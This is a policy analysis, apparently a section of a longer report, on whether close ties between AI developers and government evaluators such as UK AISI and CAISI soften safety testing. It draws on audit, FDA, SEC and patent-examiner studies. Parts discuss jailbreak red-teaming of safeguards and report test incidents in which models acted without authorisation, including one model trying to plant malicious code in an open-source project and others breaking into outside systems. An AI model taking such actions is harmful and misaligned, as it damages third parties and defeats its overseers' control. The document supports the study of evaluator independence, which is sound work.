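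In the 2017 slides, banks that had dealt with the closed office for longer reacted less when it closed, which complicates the case for closeness. Gopalan and colleagues treat this as evidence that broken relationships don't explain their main finding. Those banks may have already learned good habits from their examiners, or the examiners may have been going easy on them, so that losing those examiners made less difference.

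## Does long contact with a company soften the findings?

Evaluators who have dealt with a company for years might go easy on it because they need more work from it, have grown used to its staff and their explanations, or hope to get a job there. These causes call for different remedies. Rotating staff does little to reduce an institute's dependence on the company for access to next year's model, and a cooling-off period before evaluators can join the company doesn't stop them from becoming friends with its staff.

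Nobody seems to have measured any of these effects in government AI testing, but researchers have studied all of them in other fields. A few of those studies come close to isolating a single cause.

### Auditors who need repeat business

The strongest evidence on dependence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required its more polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 of these plants, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

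To check the existing system, engineers from independent colleges took the same readings at the same places as the auditors, soon after the auditors had left. For particulates, the fine dust in chimney gas, the auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors also reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

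Many auditors probably skipped some readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (some $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The plants had good reason to want a clean report, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the previous year.

The old system had three safeguards: an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, the regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, and a firm that cheated could lose its licence. Limiting an auditor's time at a plant evidently does little good if the plant can replace one lenient auditor with another.

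For about half the plants, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate high enough to cover the work.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones improved most, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from the arrival of more honest firms.

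The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable even with some rechecking, and if the fee was too low, a randomly assigned auditor still couldn't afford to take the readings. The researchers also have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that paying for accuracy helped. The changes didn't end false reporting. Auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

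Kalkar and colleagues propose a common fund for AI that would copy most of this package, including assigned evaluators, central payment and checks on samples of their work. The Gujarat result is a good reason to keep all these parts together.

In international supply chains, payment seems to matter much less. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers, all conducted by one large auditing firm for well-known brands. Audits listed 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand paid (an average of 5.9 rather than 6.5).

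A plausible reason for the difference is that the brand nearly always decided who would pay, and the supplier seldom seems to have chosen the auditor, whereas in Gujarat the plant chose and paid the auditor. If so, choosing the evaluator corrupts the result much more than paying does. That would be reassuring for a system where developers pay for evaluations, but it would also mean that public funding alone doesn't protect an institute if a developer can refuse it access.

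### Inspectors who come back

Short and colleagues also found that audits listed 4% fewer violations when a member of the audit team had been to the factory before. They listed 6.2 violations instead of 6.5, or roughly one fewer in every three or four audits.

Factories fix problems between audits, so a fourth audit found about 2.8 fewer violations than the first, regardless of who carried it out. Short and colleagues allowed for this decline and compared each factory with itself. The auditing firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending returning auditors to the better factories.

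There are two possible explanations for the 4%. Auditors may have become friendly with managers, or in the worst cases taken bribes, or they may have looked again at whatever worried them last time. An auditor who found blocked fire exits on the first visit may check every exit on the second and neglect the payroll records. The data can't separate these explanations. But only the first is capture, and a colleague with different interests could correct the second without anyone leaving the team.

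Auditors reported slightly fewer violations the more time they had spent at a particular factory, but experience in general made them stricter. Teams with a longer-serving member listed more violations, though with diminishing gains, and each extra in-house training course added about 0.14 violations per audit.

The evidence closest to a government evaluator's situation comes from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants. The plants neither choose nor pay the inspectors, so commercial dependence can't explain much of any softening in the findings. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, linked seven years of inspections to later product recalls. The data covered 4,767 inspections, 2,863 recalls and 2,244 plants (INFORMS, *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, 2017).

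A plant's risk of a recall was 21% higher after an inspector's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. A bad result on the first visit reliably predicted later recalls, but the results became unreliable as the inspector got to know the plant.

Recalls are a better measure than violations because a drop in violations could mean either that the inspector has become more lenient or that the plant has improved. Ball told Today's Medical Developments that recalls are "hard to manipulate".

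The 57% figure deserves some caution. An appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* counts 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits. The FDA also was not running an experiment, and perhaps it tended to send inspectors back to plants that already had problems. That would raise the recall rate even if the inspectors were as strict as ever, but it would not so easily explain why the inspection results stopped predicting recalls.

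If the link is causal, the remedy is cheap. Ball and colleagues estimate that never sending an inspector to the same plant twice would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel. They also tested a milder rule, barring an inspector only from consecutive visits to a plant. About 73% of repeat visits would have broken it.

The FDA study's finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that banks took more risks when their supervisor closed its local office. The bank studies measured how near the agency was, while the FDA study measured how often the same person visited. An agency can keep an office near the companies it supervises and still change who visits them.

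A well-known account of government staff growing familiar with the companies they oversee comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2009 its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review what its supervisors had missed before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and people were afraid to speak up. One person recalled seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

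Beim's report is much weaker evidence than the FDA study on the size of the effect, because it had no comparison group and people were explaining a disaster after it happened. It is more useful for understanding how softening works. Some of the silence came from fear of disagreeing with colleagues and superiors, and sending in new examiners would not have fixed that. An AI institute could have the same problem if a junior tester finds something alarming and a manager worries about the relationship with the developer.

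### Officials who might join the company

The studies find both leniency and toughness among officials who want jobs in industry. These officials could be lenient to please a future employer, or tough to demonstrate their skill, since companies pay well for someone who knows how to find the weak points in a case.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007, and 31% of them later left for private law firms. The study counted a case as tough if the SEC won large damages, if criminal charges accompanied it, or if the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

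SEC lawyers who left for firms that specialise in defending clients against the agency had been tougher enforcers than their colleagues. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm of middling specialisation, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had won 28% more in damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to lead to criminal charges and 7.4% more likely to name the chief executive. But there were some signs of leniency, with weaker enforcement on some measures when these lawyers worked in Washington, near senior officials, or later joined firms with many former SEC staff.

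The study's main gap is that it covers only cases the SEC brought. A lawyer could do a future employer a bigger favour by never filing the case, and the SEC doesn't publish a list of the companies it investigated but didn't bring a case against. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this and found none, but they say they couldn't test it directly.

Patent examiners did treat their future employers more leniently. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners, mostly law firms that file applications for inventors. Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to their future employers. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random among examiners in the same specialty, so the difference was not simply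 due to examiners choosing easy applications.

Hope of a job is a convincing explanation for the examiners' leniency. Examiners who later left also granted 6.2–11% more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, as one would expect if they wanted to work in that area and didn't yet know who would be hiring. The effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. The leniency also seems to have let through worse patents, since later patents cited those granted to a future employer 21–27% less often.

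These two studies conflict less than they appear to, because deHaan and colleagues mostly compared lawyers with one another, while Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms. Someone can be unusually tough in general and still go easy on one possible employer. Credit analysts may be an example, since Tabakovic and Wollmann cite two studies in which analysts gave slightly higher ratings to companies or banks that later hired them, and in one of these studies the analysts were also more accurate overall.

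A newer study weakens the optimistic view even for lawyers. Miller and Curry (2026), in *From Prosecutor to Partner*, found that federal prosecutors who later went into private practice treated corporate defendants more leniently than colleagues who stayed, most clearly when a large law firm was involved. Like the SEC lawyers, these prosecutors left for firms that defend companies. Miller and Curry suggest that a prosecutor who hopes to become a partner at a big firm may gain more from seeming reasonable than from seeming fierce. Their data are also incomplete, because they don't show when prosecutors chose to charge an individual but not the company.

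Other results suggest that regulators do not trade leniency for jobs in industry. A study of American bank regulators, described by PBS, found that they leave for banks when the economy is booming and return when times are bad. If they were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left during periods of heavy enforcement, but the researchers did not see that. Many individual favours could still go undetected in totals like these.

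CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the revolving door covers more than one practice, and the results above fit that view. Its effect seems to depend most on whether the new employer wants the skill an official shows by doing strict work, and whether the official could have helped that particular employer.

### What carries over to AI evaluators

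A government AI evaluator resembles the FDA's inspectors more than Gujarat's auditors, because the state pays for its tests. But FDA inspectors can return to a plant after a harsh report without the plant's consent. UK AISI and CAISI have no such right, so like the auditors, they depend to some extent on the companies they evaluate.

Familiarity could be a bigger problem in AI testing than in medical device inspections. The FDA study found a difference after two or three visits spread over several years, whereas UK AISI's staff met OpenAI's about once a week for a whole summer. The type of work offers some protection, though. A factory inspector has to judge whether a slightly worn seal deserves a citation, but an attack on a filter either gets through or fails, which leaves the tester little room to be lenient.

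Testers have discretion over how long to keep trying after the first attacks fail, how serious to call a weakness, and whether to accept the developer's explanation that a real attacker would never manage to exploit it. A tester who likes and trusts the company's engineers may stop a day earlier without realizing that the friendship influenced the decision.

New models also change the system between visits, so evaluators' habits go out of date faster than those of factory inspectors. This could help by forcing evaluators to look afresh, but it could also make them rely more on the developer's engineers to tell them what has changed.

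An institute can reduce familiarity without giving up close contact. One team could talk to the engineers every week while another, which had never met them, attacked the same safeguards using the same documents. If the second team regularly found weaknesses the first had missed, the institute would know it had a problem. UK AISI has enough technical staff to try this occasionally, but CAISI might struggle.

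People move between developers and the institutes in both directions. Some of UK AISI's leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, went to Anthropic in 2025. The SEC study by deHaan and colleagues is mildly reassuring about people who arrive from industry. In a smaller set of 195 lawyer-case pairings, they found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest.

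Evaluators leaving to join developers is more worrying, and the patent study is probably the closest comparison. An AI evaluator may join a developer whose models they have tested, much as a patent examiner may join a firm whose applications they have decided. Examiners were lenient towards the firm that later hired them and also towards nearby firms. There are only a few leading AI developers, and several have offices in London, where UK AISI works, so an evaluator might see them all as possible employers.

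The argument from the SEC study also applies to people who test AI models. Developers hire people who can break their models, so a tester who wants a job at OpenAI could improve their chances by defeating its filters in front of its engineers. This gives testers a reason to find difficult technical flaws and report them privately, but much less reason to publish embarrassing findings, such as evidence that a company had ignored its own safety policy.

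The general rules for officials cover some of this. For up to two years after leaving, British civil servants may need permission to take an outside job, and their department can impose conditions such as a waiting period or a ban on lobbying former colleagues. US criminal law forbids federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of a company they are negotiating a job with. After leaving, they can't represent a company before the government on specific matters they handled, and senior staff face broader limits on contacting their old agency.

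The American rules mainly restrict lobbying. They appear to allow a CAISI tester to take a purely technical job at a developer soon after testing its model, whereas certain senior bank examiners are barred from a comparable move for one year. A British department could impose a waiting period in a similar case, but it would not apply automatically.

Some American officials seem to accept lower pay to avoid restrictions on the jobs they can take after leaving government. Some of these restrictions apply only above a salary threshold, and Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found an unusual number of federal salaries just below it. The pattern was concentrated in agencies with broad regulatory powers, where an official's goodwill would be worth most to industry.

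Tabakovic and Wollmann, as well as deHaan and colleagues, raise the common objection that tighter rules would drive good people away. According to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, the payroll study estimates that tightening the restrictions would shrink the supply of government workers by only 0.14%, while removing all restrictions would increase leniency by almost 3%. These are averages from a model of the whole federal workforce. AI specialists have much better outside offers than most officials, so an institute that banned them from the industry for a year would probably lose more than 0.14% of its applicants.

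### What critical reports can and can't show

UK AISI publishes unwelcome findings about its partners. In 2026 it reported unsanctioned actions by their models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Both were among their developers' most important products, and the institute needs those companies' cooperation. If close contact had simply led UK AISI to side with the industry, it would have had good reason to withhold these results.

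The reports are weaker evidence against a milder kind of capture. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so another such finding would have told the public less, and hurt the companies less, than a new kind of problem. Findings about how a model behaves may also be easier to publish than findings about how its developer behaves. A developer might accept a report that its model attacked something without permission, but fight to keep out a sentence saying that its managers had known about the risk for months.

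More reports of the same kind would not settle the question. Suppose one institute finds ten serious problems and publishes all of them, while another finds twenty and publishes only the ten that the developers mind least. Readers would see ten critical reports from each. The second institute may even look more impressive if its longer contact with developers lets it describe those ten problems in greater depth.

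An institute's public record can also mislead without the institute lying. It may leave out a finding because the details would help attackers, because the developer has promised a fix, or because the evidence isn't quite strong enough yet. Each decision can be defensible, but if evaluators accept these reasons more readily when they like the company, the record becomes too favourable. Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluators can face limits on what they report even when the developer doesn't pay them.

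Duflo and colleagues had the same difficulty with Gujarat's audit reports. The many readings just under the limit looked suspicious, but they could also have meant that plants were spending exactly as much on cleaning their smoke as the law required. Only the engineers' second set of measurements ruled this out.

Governments could create something similar for AI. A second team, perhaps from another country's institute, could test a random sample of the same models before release and compare its findings with the first team's. More cheaply, someone with a security clearance could compare the institute's private reports with its public ones. UK AISI could also publish how many serious problems it reported to each developer in a year and how many of them it made public, which would give attackers almost no useful information.

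Until then, outsiders can test only what is on sale. If they quickly find a serious flaw in a model that the institute had reported on favourably, that is a reason to ask whether the institute was lenient. It isn't proof, because the developer may have changed the model or its safeguards after the institute finished.

### Finding more against reporting more

Suppose that closer contact helps evaluators find more problems but makes them less willing to publish what they find. Whether the public learns more depends on both effects:

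Share of real problems made public = share found × share of those reported

Suppose, as a made-up example, that evaluators at arm's length find 40% of the real problems and report 95% of those. The public then learns of 38% of the problems (0.40 × 0.95). If evaluators in close contact with the company find 70% but report only half of those, the public learns of 35% (0.70 × 0.50). The public learns of slightly more problems from the distant evaluators, even though those evaluators miss most of the problems.

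If close evaluators find 70% of the problems and distant evaluators report 38% of all problems to the public, close evaluators can be considerably softer and still tell the public more. They only need to report more than about 54% of what they find (0.38 ÷ 0.70). This threshold rises if the extra contact reveals less. If close evaluators found only 50% of the problems, they would have to report more than 76% of them.

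Studies of auditors suggest how far reporting might fall. Under Gujarat's old system, engineers' checks found about 44% of readings over the legal limit, but auditors reported only about 16%, so about 35% of violations reached the regulator. Under the new rules, about 86% did. Among supply-chain auditors, reporting fell by only 4% when an auditor returned and 8% when the supplier paid. The table applies these figures to evaluators who find 70% of the problems.

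| How reporting behaves | Share of real problems made public |
|---|---|
| As in Gujarat when plants chose and paid their auditors | About 25% |
| As in the invented example, with half reported | 35% |
| *Evaluators at arm's length, for comparison* | *38%* |
| As in Gujarat under the new rules | About 60% |
| 8% below normal, as when the supplier paid | About 61% |
| 4% below normal, as with a returning auditor | About 64% |

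"Normal" here means the 95% that distant evaluators report. These figures are roughly extrapolated from audits of chimneys and clothing factories. The Gujarat rows rest on the assumption that an honest auditor would have found every violation missing from the reports, which is fair for a chimney but might not be for an AI model.

Still, the rows fall into two groups. Familiarity on the scale that Short and colleagues measured would barely reduce the advantage of close contact, while letting companies choose a lenient auditor would eliminate it. UK AISI and CAISI probably fall somewhere between these cases, because developers can't replace them with a government institute of their choice but can stop giving them access to models.

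The calculation also leaves out repairs. If evaluators in close contact find 70% of the problems and tell the developer about all of them, the developer can fix 70%, even if the public hears of only 35%. With distant evaluators, it can fix only the 40% they find. On these numbers, a user who wants a safer product next month should prefer close contact. A legislator deciding whether developers need stricter laws might reasonably prefer distant evaluators, because problems that the company fixes in private never become part of the evidence.

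## Can the same staff help fix a system and then judge it?

Government evaluators who help a developer repair its safeguards are often the only outsiders who know enough to tell whether the repairs worked. But they may then be judging their own advice. Financial auditors call this self-review and have detailed rules about it.

### What auditors may not sell

An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors who can't see the books. Suppose the auditor also designed the company's accounting software. If the software leaves out a debt, the auditor can report the omission only by admitting its own mistake. It may also miss the omission, because people who design a system tend to check it for the errors they already thought of.

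Section 78j-1 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code forbids a firm that audits a company with publicly traded securities from also providing that company with bookkeeping, financial information systems, valuations, internal auditing, management or several other listed services. The board that oversees auditors can add to the list. The firm may still sell the company other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance and the company tells its investors. Congress added the ban in 2002, after the collapse of Enron.

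The ban protects investors from more than one problem. In *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence* (2022), the SEC's accounting staff say to consider whether auditors have a shared or conflicting interest with the client, audit their own work, act as the client's managers or employees, or advocate for it. Auditors must also appear independent to a reasonable investor who knows all the facts.

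A government evaluator earns no fee, so it has no consulting income to protect, but the other threats on the list still apply. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, writes standards that cover government auditors, and it treats self-review as a separate threat from financial interest. It also warns about auditors who discover a serious error in their own earlier work, which can be embarrassing even if nobody paid for it.

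Approval by the audit committee is the part of the audit rules least suited to AI evaluation. The committee consists of the audited company's own directors, so copying the rule exactly would let a developer decide whether its evaluators had become too involved. A ministry or a parliamentary committee could make that decision instead.

### Where advice becomes self-review

*Revised Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2022), by staff of the international ethics board for accountants (IESBA), explains when an audit firm's advice to a client creates a risk of self-review. The risk exists if the advice could affect the accounts or the controls behind them, and the audit team might then assess or rely on it. The board makes an exception for problems that come up during the audit itself, so auditors can discuss a weak control with the client and recommend improvements.

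The table applies these rules to AI evaluators.

| What evaluators might do for a developer | How the auditing rules treat the equivalent |
|---|---|
| Report a flaw and recommend an improvement | Allowed as part of an audit (IESBA) |
| Check later whether the developer followed the recommendation | Generally no threat to independence (GAO) |
| Explain in detail how to build the repair | The risk grows with the detail (IESBA) |
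| Write the developer's plan for repairs | A threat, because this is management's job (GAO) |
| Design a safeguard, then report on how well it works | A standard example of self-review (GAO) |
| Decide which repairs the developer makes | Independence is lost, whatever the precautions (GAO) |

UK AISI's repeated attacks on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse seem to belong mostly in the first two rows. But OpenAI also says that the technical teams worked together directly to understand and address particular issues. It doesn't say who came up with the fixes, so some of the work may belong in lower rows.

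The nuclear classifier is a clearer case of self-review. The NNSA wrote the list of warning signs that Anthropic built into it, supplied the example prompts on which the test conversations were based, and then checked the results. If the NNSA's experts had forgotten a warning sign, both the classifier and the test would probably have missed it, and the score would have been just as high. This problem was hard to avoid because few people outside the NNSA could have checked its list.

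### A verdict that the developer published

According to OpenAI, UK AISI thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger during the joint work. UK AISI welcomed OpenAI's post on the day it came out, so OpenAI probably reported this view fairly. The difficulty of the testers' last attacks is also some evidence that the safeguards improved.

However, the claim only compares the safeguards with earlier versions, and a weak system can improve a lot and still be weak. The people making it would also otherwise have had to conclude that a summer of their own work had achieved little. The AI Security Institute lists helping developers strengthen their security as one of two purposes of such work, and NIST credits CAISI's research and evaluations with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both institutes therefore count successful repairs among their achievements.

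Even impartial testers might have misjudged the improvement. A team that has spent months attacking one system has already tried many of its best ideas. If OpenAI had blocked only those attacks, the team would have found the system much harder to break, but newcomers with other ideas might not have. But the team also understood the system better each month, which should have made its attacks easier. Outsiders can't tell which effect was larger.

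It also matters that OpenAI itself published the verdict. It would have had little reason to do so if UK AISI had thought the safeguards had barely improved. Readers can't know how many less flattering opinions stayed private, at OpenAI or elsewhere.

The AI Security Institute could publish such verdicts itself, as it did with its critical findings on GPT-6 Astra. It may be more cautious about good news because, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, it never endorses a model's safety. Readers who don't know this can easily mistake a favourable sentence in a company's post for an endorsement.

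A reader can safely infer only that a skilled and well-informed team found OpenAI's safeguards harder to break in August 2025 than in May.

### Repairing what the test measures

Joint work creates another problem, even when evaluators are unbiased. Developers fix the weaknesses they know about, so retesting with the same attacks shows whether the developer dealt with those attacks, but not how well the system would withstand new ones.

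Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators give a developer 100 attacks that work, and the developer's repairs stop 80 of them. The repairs stop only 30 of another 100 attacks, which also worked before the repairs but which the developer has never seen. Retesting with the known attacks would show 20% getting through, but for someone who invents a new attack, the rate is closer to 70%, or three and a half times as high.

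The 80% figure is correct for known attacks, and it is useful because many real attackers copy methods they find online. But it is a mistake to report it as the strength of the whole system. If half of all attempts used known attacks, the safeguards would stop 55% of the total.

OpenAI used a set of universal jailbreaks from UK AISI both to improve its monitoring and to measure the improvement. Any score from that set would have overstated how well the monitoring handled unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI didn't publish a score, and UK AISI kept looking for new attacks, so this probably misled nobody.

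The gap between how well a system resists known attacks and unseen ones depends on the repair. Blocking one wording does almost nothing against the next, but a deeper change can stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after one jailbreak for this reason. Testing against both known and unseen attacks would show whether such a restructuring had worked.

### Why the finder often checks the repair

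People who work in software security may find these worries exaggerated, because in their field whoever finds a flaw is often the best person to check the repair. The finder understands the cause, has a working attack ready to run again, and remembers which variations nearly succeeded. Another team would have had to rebuild CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, and probably couldn't have done so in the one business day OpenAI took to fix the problem.

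People who find a flaw also have a good reason to test the repair strictly, because breaking it gives them a second success. They usually didn't write the repair, so they aren't defending their own work.

This argument is strong when the question is whether the developer has fixed a particular vulnerability. The auditing rules are mostly consistent with it, since they let auditors follow up their own recommendations. In the invented example, the staff who found the problem could rerun their 100 attacks as quickly and as well as anyone, and would correctly report that 20 still worked.

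Staff who found a system's flaws have less of an advantage in judging how hard the whole system is to break than in checking whether a particular flaw has been fixed. They are likely to try attacks similar to those they already know. If they also suggested the fix, they may test it against the same attacks they had in mind when they suggested it. A sensible arrangement would let them confirm individual fixes but use other testers, or at least different tests, before anyone made a claim about the whole system.

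### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to withhold some tests from the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming and to choose their own measures rather than just validate the company's. UK AISI has had a similar aim from early on. techUK (2024), a trade association for British technology companies, reported that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Later that year the institute said it wanted to tell developers enough to make effective repairs "without revealing our full testing methodology".

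Holding back attacks can delay repairs, because a developer can't deliberately fix a weakness it hasn't heard of. Suppose the evaluators in the example keep back 20 of their first 100 attacks. The developer stops 64 of the 80 it knows about, and the same repairs happen to stop 6 of the other 20. That is 70 in total, compared with 80 if it had known about all 100, so ten more attacks work until the evaluators share the rest. Even a few weeks' delay could be hard to defend if the product is already on sale and the attacks extract advice on biological weapons. The delay does much less harm before release.

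A small reserve also gives only a rough estimate. If repairs stop 6 of 20 unseen attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. This range is enough to show that 80% is far too optimistic, but not to compare two developers. With 100 unseen attacks, the range narrows to about 22% to 40%, but someone has to devise all 100. The evaluators can use each reserve only once, because after they explain the failures, the developer will repair those too.

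Having separate teams advise and judge deals with self-review more directly. GAO suggests leaving people who provided a service off the audit team, or having an uninvolved auditor review the work. The AI Security Institute already uses lists of named people to restrict access for security reasons, and it could use the same lists to keep advisers from judging fixes they worked on.

Using different staff to fix a system and to judge it takes more people, and CAISI has few. It also wastes knowledge, because the experts who best understand the safeguards would have to stand aside while colleagues spent weeks learning what the experts already knew. The separation would not satisfy everyone either. GAO treats all the units of an audit organisation as one body when it assesses independence. The SEC staff are stricter, and say that no precaution can make up for a breach of their independence rule.

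A second institute could repeat the test instead, provided it had stayed out of the earlier work. Its staff would not be defending their own repairs, and they would bring different habits and ideas. UK AISI and CAISI tested Anthropic's filters together, which probably helped them find more flaws, but it also meant that neither institute could then judge the result as an outsider.

The developer would also have to show its defences to another government and perhaps delay a launch by several weeks. It could refuse unless a law required it to cooperate. The second institute could reduce the burden by repeating only the final test. Its results would still be much more useful if it wrote its own attacks, since rerunning the first institute's list would repeat any gaps in it.

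The easiest remedy is to disclose publicly what help the evaluators gave. US law makes companies tell investors which additional services their auditors provide. When the law obliges government auditors to do two incompatible jobs, GAO requires them to disclose the conflict and qualify their claim to have followed the standards. The same rule would suit an institute whose government wants it both to help developers and to judge them.

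The disclosure could state in a few lines how many weaknesses the evaluators reported, which repairs they helped to design, whether the final test used new attacks, and who approved the published wording. Little of this would help an attacker. Disclosure wouldn't make the judgement more accurate, and readers would still have to decide how far to discount it. But in OpenAI's case, they would know whether "substantially strengthened" meant only that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses UK AISI found, or that its safeguards also resisted attacks it hadn't seen better than before.

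## What developers can withhold from government evaluators

Separate teams and new attacks make a judgement more reliable only if the developer provides the model. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer can refuse, provide the model late, limit the test or restrict what the evaluators publish.

A developer can withhold evidence from evaluators without putting any pressure on them. Suppose it makes ten models and offers an institute only the eight it expects to do well. Even if the evaluators tested all eight strictly and published everything they found, the developer would still look safer than it is.

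Shortening a test has a similar effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators have a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw on each working day. In 20 days they have about an 88% chance of finding it, but in four days only about 34%.

### Missing and late models before 2026

From the start, UK AISI had trouble getting models to test. In 2024 a House of Commons committee reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at an international summit the previous November. The committee wanted the next government to identify any developers that had refused, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

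In August 2025, Time magazine reported that Google had given UK AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it that March. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its international safety pledges, mainly because it had been slow to publish details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Its memorandum with the British government, which promises the institute "priority technical access", came four months later.

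A late test is still useful, but the company then has to weigh any serious repair against withdrawing a product its customers rely on.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

Until September 2026, Anthropic was one of UK AISI's most open partners. That April, the institute published an evaluation of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had received both Mythos and a related model, Fable, before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

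On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to UK AISI first. Comparable American organisations did get access, according to The Next Web's summary of a Financial Times report, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. They presumably included CAISI, but the summary doesn't name them.

The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. That appears to conflict with the MPs' findings in 2024 and with the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the safer claim that this was the first time it had happened with an Anthropic model.

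UK AISI could not make up for the loss by testing Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public on the same day. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable blocks some of the sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos allows, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulation, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. UK AISI could not check that improvement before the release.

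Anthropic didn't publicly explain its decision. It said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to a set of American organisations, and it told UK AISI that nobody outside the United States had access. As Ticong points out, Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, but UK AISI had still been able to test it.

The British government avoided criticising the company. The Cabinet Office said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told MPs that its relationships with developers let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

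Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request covered models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

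In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. The official added, "This has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out."

A rule about who tests first can leave the second tester with no time before launch, even if no one refuses it access. If a model is ready four weeks before launch and the American tests take three, UK AISI gets one week, and if they take all four, it gets no access until the model is released. This might be why UK AISI received GPT-6 Astra in time but not Mythos 5.1.

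LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the American request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That is the most likely explanation, but it hasn't been confirmed by Anthropic, which may have had other reasons to be cautious. During a UK AISI test in July, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off Anthropic's cyber safeguards. Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened its controls.

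UK AISI had also published unwelcome findings about Mythos 5 only weeks before the release. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating. But a company that isn't required to provide a model doesn't have to explain why it withheld one, so evaluators can be left wondering whether their last report was the reason.

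### How Britain got its access back

The Trump administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). LBC attributes the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. On 12 October Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list the others, so it is unclear whether the institute received Mythos 5.1.

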